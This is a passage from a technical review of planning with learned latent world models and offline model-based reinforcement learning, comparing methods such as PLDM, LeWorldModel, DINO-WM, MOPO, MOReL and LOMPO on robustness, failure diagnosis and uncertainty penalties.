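where the maximum is over all changes whose entries stay within fixed limits. In practice, one gradient step finds an approximate worst case. The training target is not quite true, since a different action would lead to a different state, but it makes the predictor less sensitive to small changes.

| Task | Gradient descent | After training on executed plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
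|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts with replanning. Adversarial training also doubled gradient descent's score for pushing a rope into shape, which then equaled CEM's, and brought it close to CEM's score for pushing loose particles into place. Gradient descent took about a tenth of CEM's time.

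Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the failure of the first remedy that missing data does not necessarily cause the gap. But the test was small, with one training pass over 500 to 6,000 executed plans. Adversarial training sharply reduced success on Wall when the changes to the latent state were too large. It also helped LeWorldModel less, raising success from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

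### Whether predicted and real transitions encode actions alike

The round-trip check assumes that a network trained to recover actions from real transitions can also recover them from predicted ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this assumption in *ATM* with the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix. They train one network to recover the action from two successive encoded images, and another to recover it from an encoded image and the predicted next state. They then test each network on both kinds of transition, which gives a 2 × 2 table of errors.

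A predictor receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that real latent states do not share. Chen and colleagues deliberately caused this fault by training LeWorldModel to make actions recoverable from predicted transitions. On OGBench-Cube, the error in recovering actions fell from 0.37 to 0.11 for predicted transitions, but only to 0.34 for real ones. Planning success rose from 74% to 78%. When they made actions recoverable from real transitions instead, the error for real transitions fell to 0.16 and planning success rose to 84%.

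Among trained models on OGBench-Cube, the error in recovering actions from real transitions had an absolute rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary prediction loss. Adding the difference between the two kinds of transition raised the correlation only to 0.82, so most of the useful information came from the error on real transitions. The combined score correctly ordered 82.8% of all pairs of models, and 98.8% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues had tuned the score on the same models, and without retuning it correctly ordered only 68.5% of pairs that compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM.

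The matrix uses recorded actions, so it rates a model before any search and cannot show whether a particular plan exploits an error in the model.

### A second description of the goal

In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) describe a Push-T problem on which CEM found a plan with a lower latent cost than the expert's (4.40 versus 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's. Their planner, LEAP, also decodes physical quantities such as positions from the last two predicted latent states and compares them with the goal's measured values, so a plan has a low cost only if both the latent state and the decoded values match the goal.

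With LeWorldModel unchanged, LEAP averaged 94.8% success across Push-T, OGBench-Cube, Reacher and Two-Room, compared with 77.5% for CEM. The gain was largest on OGBench-Cube, from 62% to 100%, and smallest on Push-T, from 88% to 90%.

Most of the gain came from the rest of LEAP's planner, which starts from a plan proposed by a network that imitates expert recordings, improves it with a fast gradient method and clips the result. In a smaller test with 50 attempts per task, this planner reached 91.0% with latent distance alone and 96.5% with both conditions, while CEM reached 77.0%. A good starting plan can keep the search close to the recorded behaviour, where the model is more accurate. LEAP requires expert data as well as measured values for the goal, which a camera image does not supply.

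### Failures that remain with true dynamics

Some planning failures remain even with a perfect predictor. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator itself and kept the encoder, the latent goal cost and CEM's budget. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on OGBench-Cube and fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on Two-Room.

Gao and colleagues logged candidates in the two planning rounds and found none that reached the goal in 127 of the 139 failures on OGBench-Cube and 86 of the 87 on Two-Room. When a set did include candidates that reached the goal, the cost almost always ranked one of them first. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. When they started CEM from a similar recorded action sequence, using the learned predictor and the same cost, success rose to 88.3% on OGBench-Cube and 98.2% on Two-Room.

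Even when CEM's later rounds contain no good candidates, the cost function may still be at fault, because it can mislead the search in the early rounds. The test covers only two tasks and one search budget, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

The result is consistent with the adversarial plans. Of 200 problems on OGBench-Cube, CEM lost 25 that it had solved, or 12.5 percentage points, and using the true dynamics gained 10.6 points. On Two-Room, adversarial plans were rare, so better predictions could correct few failures of this kind.

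### Separating search, prediction and cost failures

Researchers can distinguish the causes of a planning failure if they have a known solution, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image. Jia and colleagues compare its predicted cost with those of the candidates the planner tried. If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate, they call the failure a search failure, and otherwise a scoring failure. A scoring failure can come from the predictor or from the cost function, and applying the same cost function to real outcomes shows which.

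| Failure | Evidence | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate tried | More candidates or a better starting plan |
| Prediction | Predicted costs favour failing plans, but costs computed from real outcomes rank the plans correctly | A better predictor, or plans that stay close to the data |
| Cost | Costs rank plans wrongly even when computed from real outcomes, as latent distance does for distant goals | A different cost |

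On Push-T, CEM with DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 development problems. In 17 of them, the known solution scored better on the planning objective than all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues had recorded, so these were search failures. When they executed every recorded candidate, only the other three problems had one that succeeded. On 96 further problems, search failures accounted for 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28.

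On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures, although Tian and colleagues attribute many failures there to adversarial plans. Both explanations can apply to the same problem, because a failing plan can have a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that worked, while a third plan, which the planner never tried, has a lower cost than both.

Metaworld's robot-arm tasks gave the opposite result. CEM with DINO-WM failed on 67 of 112 problems, and all 67 were scoring failures. The cost function separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, but only 0.54 when they applied it to predictions. Prediction errors, rather than the cost function, therefore caused the failures. Jia and colleagues used goals that a single plan could reach, so this does not contradict the cost-function failures that Alrasheed and colleagues found for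 distant targets.

The effect of a larger search was consistent with this diagnosis. Quadrupling the number of candidates raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 problems, but successes went from 45 to 43.

On 168 new Metaworld problems, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 most similar recorded action sequences for each problem. Executing the average of these sequences, without using the model, solved 127 problems, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87. Much of this advantage came from retrieving by the hand's goal position, without which the average solved only 13.

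Jia and colleagues tested whether the type of failure depended only on the task by keeping Push-T and the planner fixed and storing the predictor's weights at lower precision. Scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% with 6-bit weights and 100% with 3-bit weights. JEPA-WM was less sensitive to the loss of precision, and scoring failures became the majority of its failures only at 4 bits.

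## Planning in changed mazes and with changed objects

A planner can exploit a model's errors even in a scene that matches the recordings. In use, the scene may also change in appearance (a new background colour), geometry (a moved wall or a differently shaped block) or physics (a heavier block). Latent models have planned successfully in mazes absent from their recordings, but on Push-T a new background colour made almost every plan fail. One likely reason is that the maze recordings covered several layouts, while the Push-T recordings had only one set of colours.

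### PLDM and its competitors

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared PLDM with five methods that train a policy, a network that outputs actions directly without planning. All six learned from recordings without rewards. Four of the competitors are goal-conditioned, meaning that the policy receives the current state and a goal:

- GCBC copies the recorded action, treating a later state of the same recording as the goal.
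- GCIQL, a form of reinforcement learning, estimates how useful each action is for reaching a goal.
- HIQL adds a second policy that proposes subgoals.
- CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states by contrasting real pairs with false ones.

The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance is proportional to the number of steps between two states. Its policy can move in any chosen direction through that space.

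PLDM trains its encoder and predictor together. The prediction loss compares a rollout of up to 16 steps with the encodings of the real images:

L_sim = Σ ‖ẑ(t) − z(t)‖².

The predictor therefore practises on its own outputs, as it will have to during planning. Five further terms shape the latent space:

- A variance term penalises any latent coordinate that differs too little between recordings.
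- A second variance term does the same within each recording, which favours features that change over time.
- A covariance term discourages coordinates from duplicating each other.
- An inverse-dynamics term requires a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states.
- A smoothness term penalises the distance between successive latent states.

A smoothness penalty can cause the encoding to collapse to a constant. The variance and inverse-dynamics terms counteract this because a constant encoding has no variance and contains no information about the action.

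PLDM plans with MPPI, using 500 candidates. It scores each plan by summing the distances to the goal over the whole rollout, so a plan that arrives early gets a lower, and so better, score than one that arrives at the last step.

### Poor, short and scarce recordings

The first tests used two rooms connected by one door, shown in a 64 × 64 pixel image. The agent had 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room. The standard dataset had 3 million transitions in recordings of about 90 steps, and the agent went through the door in about 35% of the recordings. In a second dataset of the same size, the agent never went through the door.

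| Method | Standard recordings | No recording goes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

PLDM came last with good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that well-directed recordings help it less because it learns only how the agent moves, while the other methods learn how to behave. PLDM came second when no recordings showed the agent going through the door, but its lead over HIQL is uncertain because HIQL's results varied by about 14 percentage points across three training runs.

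In the door test, no recording contains the passage from one room to the other, so the model has to extrapolate for a step that every successful plan must include. PLDM failed about two-thirds of the time, but HILP succeeded every time, so the recordings contained enough information to solve the task.

Shorter recordings cause a related problem. Crossing the scene from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, so no 16-step recording contains both corners. Goal-conditioned methods take their training goals from the same recording as the start, and they failed when recordings were short. PLDM needs only single transitions, which a planner can chain into a longer route than any in the data. Sobal and colleagues rate PLDM as average at joining short recordings, HILP as good and the other four methods as poor.

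Random movement also keeps starts and goals close together. The two furthest points of a trajectory were on average 28 pixels apart in the standard recordings, but only 10 when the agent chose each direction at random. PLDM and HILP did better with such recordings than the goal-conditioned methods, because a random step still shows what an action does.

PLDM did best of the six methods when data was scarce, succeeding almost half the time with a few thousand transitions, or a few dozen standard recordings' worth. Tuning may explain part of this advantage, because Sobal and colleagues adjusted PLDM's learning rate and loss weights to the size of the dataset but kept the other methods' settings fixed in the two rooms. The door test doesn't have this problem, since PLDM used the same settings with and without recordings through the door.

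### Mazes absent from the recordings

To test new layouts, Sobal and colleagues generated PointMaze mazes on a 4 × 4 grid, with between half and three quarters of the cells open. Each training set had a million transitions of random movement, divided among 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. The agent received a top-down view of the maze and its own velocity. In the test, it had to reach goals at least three cells away in 40 mazes that were not in the training data.

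PLDM had the highest success rate at every number of training mazes, and it generalised even after training on only five. The other methods, including HILP, failed in the new mazes, although all six methods had succeeded 97% to 100% of the time when trained and tested in a single fixed maze. A policy can learn which way to go at each point of a known maze, but the same point may need a different action in a new maze. PLDM can plan a new route as long as it correctly predicts that walls stop the ball.

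In a second test, the models trained on five mazes had to plan in mazes increasingly different from those five. Sobal and colleagues measured the difference as the number of grid cells that would have to switch between open and wall to match the nearest training maze. As this number grew, every method except PLDM succeeded less often.

PLDM's network design probably helped. For the mazes, its latent state is a map of 26 × 26 positions with 18 features each, and the predictor applies the same small filters at every position. After three layers, the prediction at each position depends mainly on a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. A new maze is therefore a new arrangement of familiar pieces, such as an open cell with a wall on its left. LeWorldModel compresses the whole image into one vector, so its design does not make predictions transfer from one part of a maze to another.

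The test also changed only the wall positions. The colours, the ball and its response to force stayed the same, and the training data already included different layouts.

Sobal and colleagues also adapted PLDM to a different task without retraining the model. They reversed the sign of its cost so that the agent fled from a pursuer instead of approaching a goal. PLDM evaded the pursuer more often than HILP, which they adapted by reversing its direction of movement.

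This flexibility makes PLDM slow. A 200-step episode in the two rooms took 13.4 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. All the tests were simple navigation tasks, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to physical robots.

### New colours, sizes and shapes on Push-T

Maes and colleagues tested three models on Push-T, changing one property of the scene at a time. The platform keeps the new value constant throughout each episode. The models had trained on expert recordings with the standard colours and shapes.

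These are the success rates for most of the changes. The target marker is the green outline that Push-T draws on the table.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Marker colour | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Pusher size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
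| Pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Marker position | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher angle | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Pusher velocity | 16% | 16% | 14% |

LeWorldModel's success rate in the first row is 51%, far below its 94% in the standard test, because the starts and goals come from random movement instead of expert recordings. A new background colour lowers the rate from 51% to 6%.

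The appendix omits the number of attempts in each row, but the first row's exact figure, 50.8%, fits 130 successes in 256 attempts. The other rows contain only even percentages, as they would with 50 attempts, in which case LeWorldModel's 6% would be three successes. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between 12% and 22%, but not the difference between 51% and 6%.

PLDM's score of 52% with a changed pusher shape, twice LeWorldModel's, is the one clear exception to the pattern. Maes and colleagues call PLDM remarkably robust to this change but offer no explanation. One surprising figure among 39 is weak evidence of a general strength.

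DINO-WM succeeded only 20% of the time, and its success rate stayed steady when the pusher, block or marker changed colour. Its image network, DINOv2, had trained on about 124 million varied images, so it may recognise objects in many colours. But a success rate that low has little room to fall. Some of the successes may also come from problems that need hardly any pushing. Maes and colleagues don't report a success rate for random actions, which would show how many.

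A finer test varied the background over the whole colour wheel. LeWorldModel did well on backgrounds close to the original white, but its success collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. It tolerated green better than other colours, and it had at least been trained on images containing green, since the marker is green. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between objects and background.

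In another test, solid squares covered parts of the image. A few squares did little harm, but success fell quickly as their number increased.

Appearance may not explain the whole drop in the table. LeWorldModel's success fell to 16% when only the pusher's initial velocity was changed, although a single image doesn't show velocity, and to 14% when only its angle was changed. The tests with a changed property may therefore share some other difference from the unchanged test. Repeating the procedure with every property set to its usual value would show how much that difference affects success.

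The goal image also matters. If it keeps the old background while the live scene has a new one, the latent goal cost compares two differently coloured images, and no action can remove that difference. It is unclear from the description of the tests whether the goal images had the new colours.

The two studies also use different versions of PLDM. The version in Maes and colleagues' platform encodes each image as one vector and trains on one-step predictions from real images. Its Push-T results are therefore weak evidence of how well the map-based version from the mazes would handle new colours.

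### What prediction error reveals about failed plans

On Push-T, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans still overlapped even when all the scene's properties changed at once. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure.

Prediction error can still reveal that conditions have changed. Suppose that 94% of plans succeed in familiar scenes, where the typical error is 1, and 51% succeed in unfamiliar scenes, where the typical error is 3. Suppose also that error does not predict success within either kind of scene. An agent that measures an error of 3 should then lower its estimate of success from 94% to 51%, but it still cannot tell which of its plans in the unfamiliar scene will fail.

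The overlap does not show that prediction errors are harmless. The error is measured as the mean squared error over a trajectory, which weights every latent coordinate equally. An error in the block's position, which may ruin a plan, therefore counts the same as an equally large error in a coordinate that has no effect on the plan. The measurement also covers only the trajectory being examined. If the model wrongly rated a better plan as worse, the planner rejected that plan, and its error never appears in the comparison.

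For the same reason, we cannot tell from the data whether planning fails because the inputs are unfamiliar or because the predictions are bad. A new background can distort the encoding of the current image, the predicted effect of an action, or the distance to the goal. Replacing the predictor with the simulator, as Gao and colleagues did, could distinguish these causes. If planning in the new colours still failed with the true dynamics, the predictor could not be the only problem.

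### TD-MPC2 without new experience

The same platform includes TD-MPC2, a world model that learns to predict rewards and long-term value as well as the next latent state. It also trains a policy to choose actions with high predicted value, and its planner uses the policy's suggestions. Trained only on recordings, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of attempts on Push-T and 4% on OGBench-Cube. GCBC reached 75% and 84% by copying the recorded actions, so the data was good enough to solve most of the problems.

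Maes and colleagues conjecture that TD-MPC2 chooses actions unlike those in the data, and that the predictor is wrong about them. To rule out a programming error, they also let TD-MPC2 learn online on nine simulated control tasks. It scored higher than Soft Actor-Critic, an established reinforcement-learning method, on seven tasks and almost as high on the other two. Unlike an agent that learns offline, one that learns online can execute an overrated action, observe the worse-than-expected result and correct its estimate.

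A PCA plot of TD-MPC2's latent states supports the conjecture. Expert trajectories stay among the training states, but trajectories from TD-MPC2's policy soon leave them. This separation also exists in the full latent space, because PCA projection never increases the distance between two states. However, the plot does not show that leaving the training states caused the failures, because a policy that fails for any other reason will also end up in states that experts never visit.

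Free search over actions is not a sufficient explanation either, because LeWorldModel's planner also searches freely and reached 94% after training on the same recordings. TD-MPC2's policy may do worse because it is optimised throughout training against uncorrected value estimates, whereas LeWorldModel's planner searches for only 30 rounds and has no learned value to exploit.

### A higher score on six unseen shapes

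Wu and colleagues found that LeWorldModel succeeded in 79% of attempts with block shapes it had never encountered. This seems to contradict the 12% that Maes and colleagues measured with a changed block shape. Both studies used models trained on the T-shaped block, the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates, goals 25 steps away and a limit of 50 steps. They differed in how they chose the problems:

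| | Maes and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of starts and goals | Recordings of random movement | Expert actions for the T, replayed with a new block |
| Shapes | Varied by the platform | L, Z, plus, I, small t and square |
| Success with the T | 51% | 91% to 96% |
| Success with other shapes | 12% | 79% |
| Success of random actions | Not reported | 10% |

Wu and colleagues put each new block where the T had been and repeated the expert's movements, so every goal could be reached with actions typical of the training data. In the other test, random actions led to the goal, and the arrangements of pusher and block were also less like those in the training data.

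The replayed actions may also have produced easier goals. A push that an expert aimed at the arm of a T may miss a square altogether, and Wu and colleagues note that some shapes stop moving after the first pushes. The goal image then differs from the start image mainly in the position of the pusher, so a model can solve the problem by predicting the pusher correctly, even if it cannot predict how the new block turns.

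The results for distant goals support the same conclusion. With unseen shapes, LeWorldModel reached 62% of goals 50 steps away and 44% of those 75 steps away. With the T-shaped block it had trained on, it reached 44% to 57% at 50 steps and 19% to 21% at 75. A model is unlikely to predict unfamiliar blocks better than familiar ones, so the goals for the unseen shapes were probably easier.

Random actions reached only 10% of the nearest goals and 3% of the furthest, so easy goals do not fully explain LeWorldModel's success. Its planning clearly helped with the new shapes. To tell how much of that planning involved the block, we would need success rates on only those problems in which the block has to move a certain distance, and neither study reports them.

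The two scores are therefore compatible. A new shape need not disrupt planning when the movements are familiar (79%), but it can when they are unfamiliar (12%). A fair comparison would test the same shapes with both kinds of starts and goals.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether replacing LeWorldModel's training penalty, SIGReg, with VISReg improves transfer to new shapes. VISReg pushes the latent states towards the same Gaussian distribution but controls their centre, scale and shape separately. It did slightly worse than SIGReg with batches of 128 examples, at 77%, but reached 82% with batches of 256 or 512. Larger batches let VISReg match the Gaussian more closely, which Wu and colleagues credit for the improvement. This gain is small compared with the gap between 12% and 79%.

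### Surprise at teleported and recoloured objects

If prediction error rose clearly when the scene changed, the agent could at least stop or switch to a safer controller. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues tested for such a rise with a method from developmental psychology, where researchers show infants impossible events and measure their surprise. The paper defines a model's surprise as the difference between the predicted and the observed future.

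They compared normal trajectories from Two-Room, Push-T and OGBench-Cube with two altered versions. In one version an object suddenly changed colour, and in the other one or more objects jumped to random positions. Jumps raised the prediction error significantly on all three tasks (p < 0.01). Colour changes raised it less, and the increase was not significant.

Maes and colleagues take this as evidence that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical than to visual changes. The result is less encouraging for monitoring, because changing the colour of the pusher or block cut planning success on Push-T by more than half, yet a colour change may not clearly affect the prediction error.

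When a colour changes in the middle of an episode, the predictor starts from images in the old colour but has to predict an image in the new one, so any effect of colour on the encoding appears as a jump at that moment. When the colours are new throughout the episode, the current and next images have the same unfamiliar colour, so there is no jump.

Suppose a new colour shifts the block's encoded position three units to the right in every image. As long as the pusher does not touch the block, the predictor correctly predicts that the encoded position will stay the same, so the prediction error is zero. But the planner sends the pusher three units too far to the right, and the error appears only when the push misses.

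The surprise test also recoloured objects, whereas planning success dropped most when the background, which fills most of the image, was recoloured. A non-significant result may simply mean that the test had too few trajectories to detect a small effect. The test did not involve planning, so it cannot show whether LeWorldModel could still reach its goals after either change.

### Changed mass and friction

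Teleporting an object is an extreme violation of physics, while a heavier block or a rougher table causes a much smaller error at each step. If a push moves the block four units instead of the predicted five, the error is one unit, but a teleported block may land on the other side of the table. A large response to teleportation is therefore no evidence that a model would detect a change in mass.

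The platform of Maes and colleagues lets researchers change mass, density, friction and gravity, but the published tests change none of them. Sobal and colleagues also kept the ball's physics the same in their new mazes. Wu and colleagues' new shapes did change how the block responds to a push, but the shape is visible in the image. Mass and friction are usually invisible until something moves. A predictor that receives several past images could in principle infer them from the motion, but training does not require this if every recording has the same mass and friction.

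A simple case shows how replanning could help. Let D be the distance to the goal, and suppose the agent really moves k times as far as the model predicts. A plan that should cover the whole distance leaves a gap of (1 − k)·D, and n such plans leave

(1 − k)ⁿ·D.

If friction halves every movement, k is 0.5. An agent that starts 10 units from the goal is then 5 units away after one plan and 2.5 after two. The standard test allows only two plans. If a slippery surface doubles every movement, k is 2. The agent then overshoots the goal by 10 units, turns round and overshoots by 10 again, so it never gets closer however often it replans.

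Taking shorter steps between observations solves this. If the agent executes only a fifth of the planned distance before it replans, the remaining gap is multiplied by 1 − k/5 each time, which is 0.6 even on the slippery surface. Overshooting causes more problems in real pushing, because a block that slides too far may also turn or end up out of reach.

Replanning works here because each new image shows the agent's actual position. It protects less against a colour change that distorts the encoding, because every new image is encoded with the same distortion.

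## Offline learning from images with an uncertainty penalty

The planners in most of the tests so far score a plan by its predicted outcome, even if the model has learned little about the plan's actions. A pessimistic agent also lowers the score wherever the model may be wrong. Researchers developed this idea in offline reinforcement learning, where the recorded data include rewards and the agent trains a policy on imagined rollouts instead of searching for a plan at every step. On several image-based tasks, including one with a real robot arm, an agent with such a penalty succeeded where the same kind of agent without it failed. But the usual measure of uncertainty, disagreement among several models, misses errors the models share, and part of the penalty's benefit seems to come from correcting a different fault.

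### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives the penalty from a bound on the return, which is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a further factor of γ at each step. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π and η̂(π) the return the model predicts for it. Assume the rewards are known, so only the predicted states can be wrong.

1. Let V(s) be the true return from state s onwards. At one step of a rollout, the model puts the agent in ŝ′ when the action would really lead to s′. This mistake changes the return by G = V(ŝ′) − V(s′), or by the difference of the averages if the dynamics are random.
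2. Imagine following the model for j steps and the real environment afterwards. With j = 0 this gives η(π), and as j grows it approaches η̂(π). Raising j by one adds exactly one discounted mistake. Hence η̂(π) − η(π) is γ times the expected discounted sum of G along the model's rollouts.
3. G is at most a constant c times the model's error. If V has a Lipschitz constant L_v and the dynamics are deterministic, then |G| ≤ L_v·‖ŝ′ − s′‖. Without that assumption, c depends on the largest possible reward.
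4. Let u(s, a) be an estimate that is never smaller than the model's error, and let ε(π) be its expected discounted sum along the model's rollouts. With λ = γ·c,

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − λ·ε(π).

The agent can maximise the right-hand side by subtracting λ·u from the reward at every imagined step. The resulting policy π* satisfies η(π*) ≥ η(π) − 2λ·ε(π) for every other policy π. The factor of 2 appears because the model can underestimate π's return by λ·ε(π) and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. π* should therefore be at most slightly worse than the policy that made the recordings, since the model is accurate on those recordings.

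The theoretical weight can be far too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V can be as large as 100. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step then incurs a penalty of up to 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. The bound also holds only if u is at least as large as the model's error, even in situations missing from the dataset. The same difficulty arises with e in the bound on rollout error.

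MOPO therefore estimates u with a heuristic and lets the user choose λ. It trains several neural networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and it sets u to the largest predicted standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

MOPO was tested on simulated robots, using measured positions and speeds instead of images. In one test, the recordings showed a two-legged "cheetah" learning to run, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, the return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. But the penalty did not always help. On a hopping robot, with recordings from one fully trained and one partly trained policy, MOPO scored 24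 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The version without the penalty scored 56, and plain imitation scored 112.

### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. The method divides state-action pairs into known ones, where it can guarantee a small model error, and unknown ones. An unknown pair sends the imagined agent to a halting state, where it stays permanently and receives a low reward at every step. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a pair as unknown if the predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than the threshold.

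MOPO and MOReL differ when a good route includes a short stretch that the data cover poorly. MOPO's agent can accept the penalty for a few steps to reach later rewards, while MOReL's agent halts at the first unknown step. MOReL subtracts nothing when uncertainty is below its threshold, although small model errors can still add up.

MOReL's bound on the loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. Even with unlimited recordings from the same policies, the bound allows a loss of up to 73 if the best policy enters unknown territory after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it does so after 500. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset.

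The low reward matters as well as the halt. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halting state but gives it a reward of zero. A zero reward discourages the agent only if it would otherwise have earned positive rewards.

### LOMPO takes the penalty into latent space

An ensemble of models that each predict whole images needs a lot of memory and computation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with LOMPO, which measures disagreement between predicted latent states. The ensemble members share one encoder, one decoder and one recurrent network that summarises the past. They differ only in the small network that predicts the random part of the next latent state.

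1. Train the model on recorded image sequences. At each step, pick one member of the ensemble at random and train it to match the encoding of the next real image. This keeps all members in the same latent space and costs no more than training a single model.
2. Encode the recordings and start imagined rollouts from the resulting latent states.
3. At each imagined step, let the policy choose an action, and let a randomly chosen member produce the next latent state z′.
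4. Compute u, the variance across the ensemble of log T_i(z′ | z, a), where T_i is the probability density that member i assigns to z′. It is zero when all members consider z′ equally likely.
5. Subtract λ·u from the average predicted reward.
6. Train the policy and its value estimates on equal amounts of recorded and imagined steps.

MOPO's bound also holds in latent space if the latent state contains everything needed to predict the next one and the uncertainty estimate u is an upper bound on the model's error. LOMPO assumes the first condition and uses a heuristic for the second.

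The four simulated tasks were to make a two-legged robot walk, turn a valve with a three-fingered claw, flip a pen with a robot hand, and open a door with an arm. For the valve and pen tasks, the data also included measured joint positions. Rafailov and colleagues recorded a reinforcement-learning agent at different points in its training. The "medium-replay" data cover training until the agent is about half as good as an expert, the "medium-expert" data cover the rest of training, and the "expert" data come only from the finished policy.

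The comparison included a latent model without the penalty, imitation, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which uses no dynamics model and lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert:

| Task | Data | LOMPO | No penalty | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | medium-replay | 74.9 | 44.7 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Walking | medium-expert | 91.7 | 76.3 | 45.1 | 15.6 |
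| Walking | expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 11.8 |
| Valve | medium-replay | 71.8 | 72.4 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Valve | medium-expert | 100.4 | 96.2 | 30.3 | 27.6 |
| Valve | expert | 99.2 | 90.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Pen | medium-replay | 82.8 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 46.7 |
| Pen | medium-expert | 94.6 | 0.0 | 43.5 | 41.8 |
| Pen | expert | 96.1 | 0.2 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| Door | medium-expert | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
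| Door | expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The penalty was essential for flipping the pen but made little difference to turning the valve. In the last two rows, LOMPO opened the door after training on mixed recordings but never after training on expert ones, although imitation worked almost perfectly with the expert recordings. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of expert data. A dynamics model trained on recordings without mistakes has no examples of what mistakes lead to. They suggest that expert recordings sufficed for the valve and the pen because those robots stay in one place, so even an expert's slightly random actions cover much of the dynamics.

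The real-robot test reused 1,000 recordings from another study, in which an arm had explored a cluttered desk with a drawer. The recordings had no rewards, so the researchers labelled 200 images by hand as "open" or "closed" and trained a classifier, whose output served as the reward. From camera images alone, LOMPO's policy found the handle and pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 attempts, and closed it completely in 19 (76%). LOMPO without the penalty never succeeded, and neither did an agent that trained on latent states without imagined rollouts or a video-prediction model with the cross-entropy method. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that LOMPO's incomplete attempts came from the classifier rating a slightly open drawer as closed, a kind of error that disagreement about the next latent state does not measure.

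### Choosing the weight

Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and a total disagreement of 4, and plan B has a predicted return of 8 and a total disagreement of 0.5. With a penalty weight of λ, their scores are 10 − 4λ and 8 − 0.5λ, so B scores higher when λ > 4/7. A third plan, C, repeats a mediocre recording and has a predicted return of 3 and no disagreement.

| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
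|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 7.95 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 | B |
| 20 | −70 | −2 | 3 | C |

If the true returns are 2 for A, 7.5 for B and 3 for C, the agent needs a penalty weight between 4/7 and 10 to choose B, the best option. With a smaller weight, it chooses A, whose predicted return is wrong by 8. With a larger weight, it chooses C and loses 4.5 of the 7.5 available in order to avoid an error of 0.5 in the prediction for B.

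These limits depend on the units of u. LOMPO's u is a variance of log-probabilities, so a penalty weight that works for one model may be wrong for another. Finding a good weight usually requires trying several policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### When the models agree and are wrong

An ensemble reveals only the part of the error on which its members differ. Suppose five models predict that a push will move a block between 4.9 and 5.1 units, but the block moves only 4 because it is heavier than any in the recordings. The models nearly agree, yet each is wrong by about 1 unit. Models trained on the same recordings can easily share such a mistake.

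A shared encoder is another source of error that affects every member of the ensemble. In the earlier example, a block's new colour shifts its encoded position by three units, so every member receives the same wrong latent state. That state looks like an ordinary block in a slightly different place, which the recordings cover well. The members therefore agree on what a push will do, and all of them are wrong by three units. Training more members does not help, because they all start from the same encoding.

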